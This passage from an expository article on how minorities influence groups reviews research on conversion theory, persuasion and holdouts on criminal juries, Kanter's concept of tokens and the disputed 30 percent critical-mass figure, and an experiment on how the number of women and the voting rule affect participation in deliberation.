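How the researchers described the minority also mattered. When they described it as an unusual social group, such as gay students or an international feminist organisation, people agreed with it less on direct questions than on indirect ones. When they described it only as a percentage of the population, the difference disappeared. In one of Wood and colleagues' own experiments, students who defined themselves partly by not belonging to a certain minority moved away from their opinion on an issue after learning that the minority shared it. An unpopular minority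 can therefore lose support for its position by announcing it.

Later experiments have given conversion theory some support. In 2003 studies of what people count as a drug, Tafani, Souchet and colleagues found that a consistent minority changed people's underlying idea of drugs more than a consistent majority did, and the change was still there ten days later. But in an earlier study, Mugny found that a minority had no direct or indirect influence when he told participants that the task involved optical illusions. Under those conditions, the majority changed both what people said and what they thought. Participants who could easily explain the minority's error apparently saw no need to consider its answer.

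### Juries

Juries make binding decisions, and most American criminal juries must be unanimous. One juror can therefore block a verdict, but a minority must convince everyone else to get the verdict it wants.

A minority rarely prevails in small groups that talk face to face. Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, in *The Hung Jury*, cite a review by Dennis Devine and colleagues, which found that the verdict most jurors favour at first becomes the jury's verdict about 90 percent of the time. Hans and colleagues also surveyed jurors, judges and lawyers in 382 serious criminal trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Of the 89 juries in which a strong majority wanted to convict at the first vote, 11 acquitted. Of the 71 in which a strong majority wanted to acquit, three convicted.

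The difference between 12 and 4 percent fits experiments with mock juries, where a minority does better when it wants to acquit than when it wants to convict. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr found that mock juries acquitted 94 percent of the time when two thirds of the jurors favoured acquittal, but convicted only 67 percent of the time when two thirds favoured conviction. This may be because a juror who wants to acquit needs only to raise a reasonable doubt. But the real trials had so few reversals that chance alone would produce a gap as large as 12 versus 4 percent about one time in ten. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) analysed 367 of the same trials and found no such advantage. Large majorities got their verdict 89 percent of the time when they favoured conviction and 87 percent when they favoured acquittal.

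These figures probably understate how often a minority persuades the others, because juries often discuss the case before they first vote. Only about two jurors in ten said their jury voted at the start, and four in ten said it first voted midway through deliberations or later. If three jurors win over four others in the first hour and the jury then votes, all seven are counted as the initial majority.

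In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that 5.5 percent of criminal juries hung, or failed to agree on a verdict. Around 2000, the average in large urban state courts was 6.2 percent. In a study of four cities, 45 percent of the hung juries had only one or two jurors in the minority at the final vote, but these jurors had seldom started out alone. Only two juries hung after a strong majority at the first vote. Kalven and Zeisel had concluded from a much smaller sample that a holdout needs allies early on.

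A dissenter is more likely to have an ally on a larger jury. If one person in five would see the evidence differently from the rest, a jury of six has a 35 percent chance of including at least two such people, and a jury of 12 has a 73 percent chance. This is consistent with Roper's *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency*, a study of 110 simulated juries in which larger juries hung more often.

Most jurors who disagree with the rest eventually vote with them. Waters and Hans asked jurors what verdict they would have given if it had been entirely up to them. About 10 percent disagreed with their jury's predominant view, and 38 percent of juries had at least one dissenter. Of the 351 dissenters, 269 conformed and 82 held out until the jury hung.

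| Dissenting juror's own verdict | Held out | Conformed |
|---|---|---|
| Not guilty, when the majority favoured conviction | 59 (35%) | 108 (65%) |
| Guilty, when the majority favoured acquittal | 23 (12.5%) | 161 (87.5%) |

Some of the jurors who conformed may have been reporting what they thought before the discussion changed their minds. But on average they were less satisfied with the verdict than jurors in the majority and thought the legally correct outcome less fair, so the majority seems to have won their votes without fully persuading them.

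A hung jury is only a partial success for the minority, because the prosecutor can try the case again. An experienced prosecutor told Kalven and Zeisel that about half of hung juries amounted to acquittals, because the case was dropped or the defendant was acquitted later. Hanging the jury therefore helps a minority that wants to acquit much more than one that wants to convict.

Oregon and Louisiana used to accept verdicts that were not unanimous, and Kalven and Zeisel found that juries there hung about half as often as elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1972 and ended it in 2020. The comparison is weak evidence because it includes only 64 trials from the two states, so half the usual rate amounts to about two hung juries.

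### Tokens and the 30 percent figure

Jurors are in a minority when they disagree with the others about the case, but people can also be in a minority because of who they are, whatever they think. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied women in this position at a large American company for her 1977 book *Men and Women of the Corporation*. Women made up a small part of its sales force, and a saleswoman was often the only woman on her team.

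Kanter called people in this position tokens. Because they stand out, others watch them more closely, and their mistakes count against others like them. The majority exaggerates its differences from them. Its members also expect tokens to fit stereotypes, so they may treat a saleswoman as a mother or a secretary. Kanter thought these pressures came from the group's proportions and would also affect a lone man among women.

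Kanter called groups with a minority of up to about 15 percent "skewed" and those with a minority of around 35 percent "tilted". In a tilted group, members of the minority can form alliances and begin to influence how the group works. She described a gradual change and did not claim that there was a threshold at 30 percent.

The 30 percent figure later became a political target. According to *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012), the United Nations, the European Union, the African Union and the Organization of American States have all called for women to hold at least 30 percent of places in political bodies. The 30% Club, which began in Britain in 2010, campaigns for the same share on company boards. Such a target can be worthwhile for fairness, whether or not anything special happens at 30 percent.

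The Danish political scientist Drude Dahlerup questioned the idea of a threshold in 1988, when women held about 30 percent of the seats in several Nordic parliaments. She considered the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction misleading because people are not particles. Attitudes to women had also changed as their numbers rose, which made it hard to attribute any change in politics to the numbers. She proposed looking instead for "critical acts", such as recruiting other women, introducing quotas or passing equality laws, which improve the minority's position and make further change easier.

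In articles published in 2006 and 2008, Sarah Childs and Mona Lena Krook argued that later writers had misread both Kanter and Dahlerup as supporting a fixed number. They wrote that research on legislatures didn't support one, because a few women sometimes achieve more than many, and a rise in their numbers can provoke resistance from men. They suggested studying "critical actors", the particular legislators, some of them men, who start policies that benefit women and persuade others to support them.

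Their objection is partly about unity. Women who hold 30 percent of a parliament's seats usually belong to different parties and vote with them rather than as a bloc. Ten women who always vote together may influence a close vote more than 30 who split the same way as the men.

### Numbers under two voting rules

Karpowitz and colleagues tested how the number of women in a group and its voting rule work together. They randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, each with between zero and five women. Each group discussed how to redistribute money that its members would earn later by correcting spelling mistakes. The group could let everyone keep their own earnings, guarantee a minimum income or share everything equally. Half of the groups decided by majority vote and half had to decide unanimously.

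The researchers recorded how long each person spoke. If everyone spoke equally, each would take up 20 percent of the conversation.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 22% | 18% | 21% |
| 2 | 17% | 22% | 18% | 22% |
| 3 | 16% | 26% | 17% | 24% |
| 4 | 20% | 18% | 18% | 29% |

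Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke much less than the men. Women spoke as much as men only when they were four of the five members, far above 30 percent. Under unanimity, a lone woman spoke nearly as much as each man, but a lone man among four women spoke far more than any of them. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that when every vote is necessary, the group feels it should hear everyone, which encourages whoever is outnumbered. Kanter's view that tokens suffer regardless of sex doesn't fit these results well, since a lone man under majority rule spoke almost as much as the average woman in his group.

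Afterwards, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. When a group had one or two women, a woman was named most often or tied for first in four of 16 groups under unanimity (25 percent) and two under majority rule (13 percent). If influence were unrelated to sex, one would expect between four and five under each rule. When a group had three or four women, a woman was named most often in 53 percent of groups under unanimity and 73 percent under majority rule. The pattern matches that for speaking time, but there were only six to ten groups for each combination of number of women and decision rule. The results for groups with three women under majority rule also contradict the researchers' prediction that the gap would begin to close at that number.

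Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant (*Gender Inequality in Deliberation*) studied interruptions in the same discussions. In groups with few women and majority rule, women received more hostile interruptions than supportive ones, and both they and the other members saw them as less influential. When groups had many women or had to decide unanimously, women received more supportive interruptions than hostile ones.

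### From opinions to decisions

Karpowitz and colleagues deliberately measured who spoke and who seemed influential, not whose preferences won. In later work on the experiment, the researchers report that groups in which women had more authority chose to give more to the poor. This is closer to evidence of an effect on the outcome, but women's authority depended partly on how a group's discussion went, which the researchers could not assign at random.

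The slide experiments give a rough idea of how much persuasion adds to a minority's voting strength. Suppose a consistent minority converts a tenth of the others, as in 1976, and everyone else votes against it. In a group of 100, it would need about 45 members to win a simple majority vote instead of 51, because 45 plus a tenth of the remaining 55 is just over half. The share converted may be higher on questions of opinion, where the others can't see the answer on a screen, and lower in an open vote, where people have to side with an unpopular group in front of everyone.

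A minority can also improve a group's decision when the group doesn't adopt the minority's position. In an experiment that Nemeth and Joel Wachtler published in 1983, groups of six looked for a simple figure hidden in more complicated ones. People who heard two confederates give an unusual answer copied it less often than people who heard it from four, but found more correct answers that nobody had mentioned, even when the two confederates were wrong.
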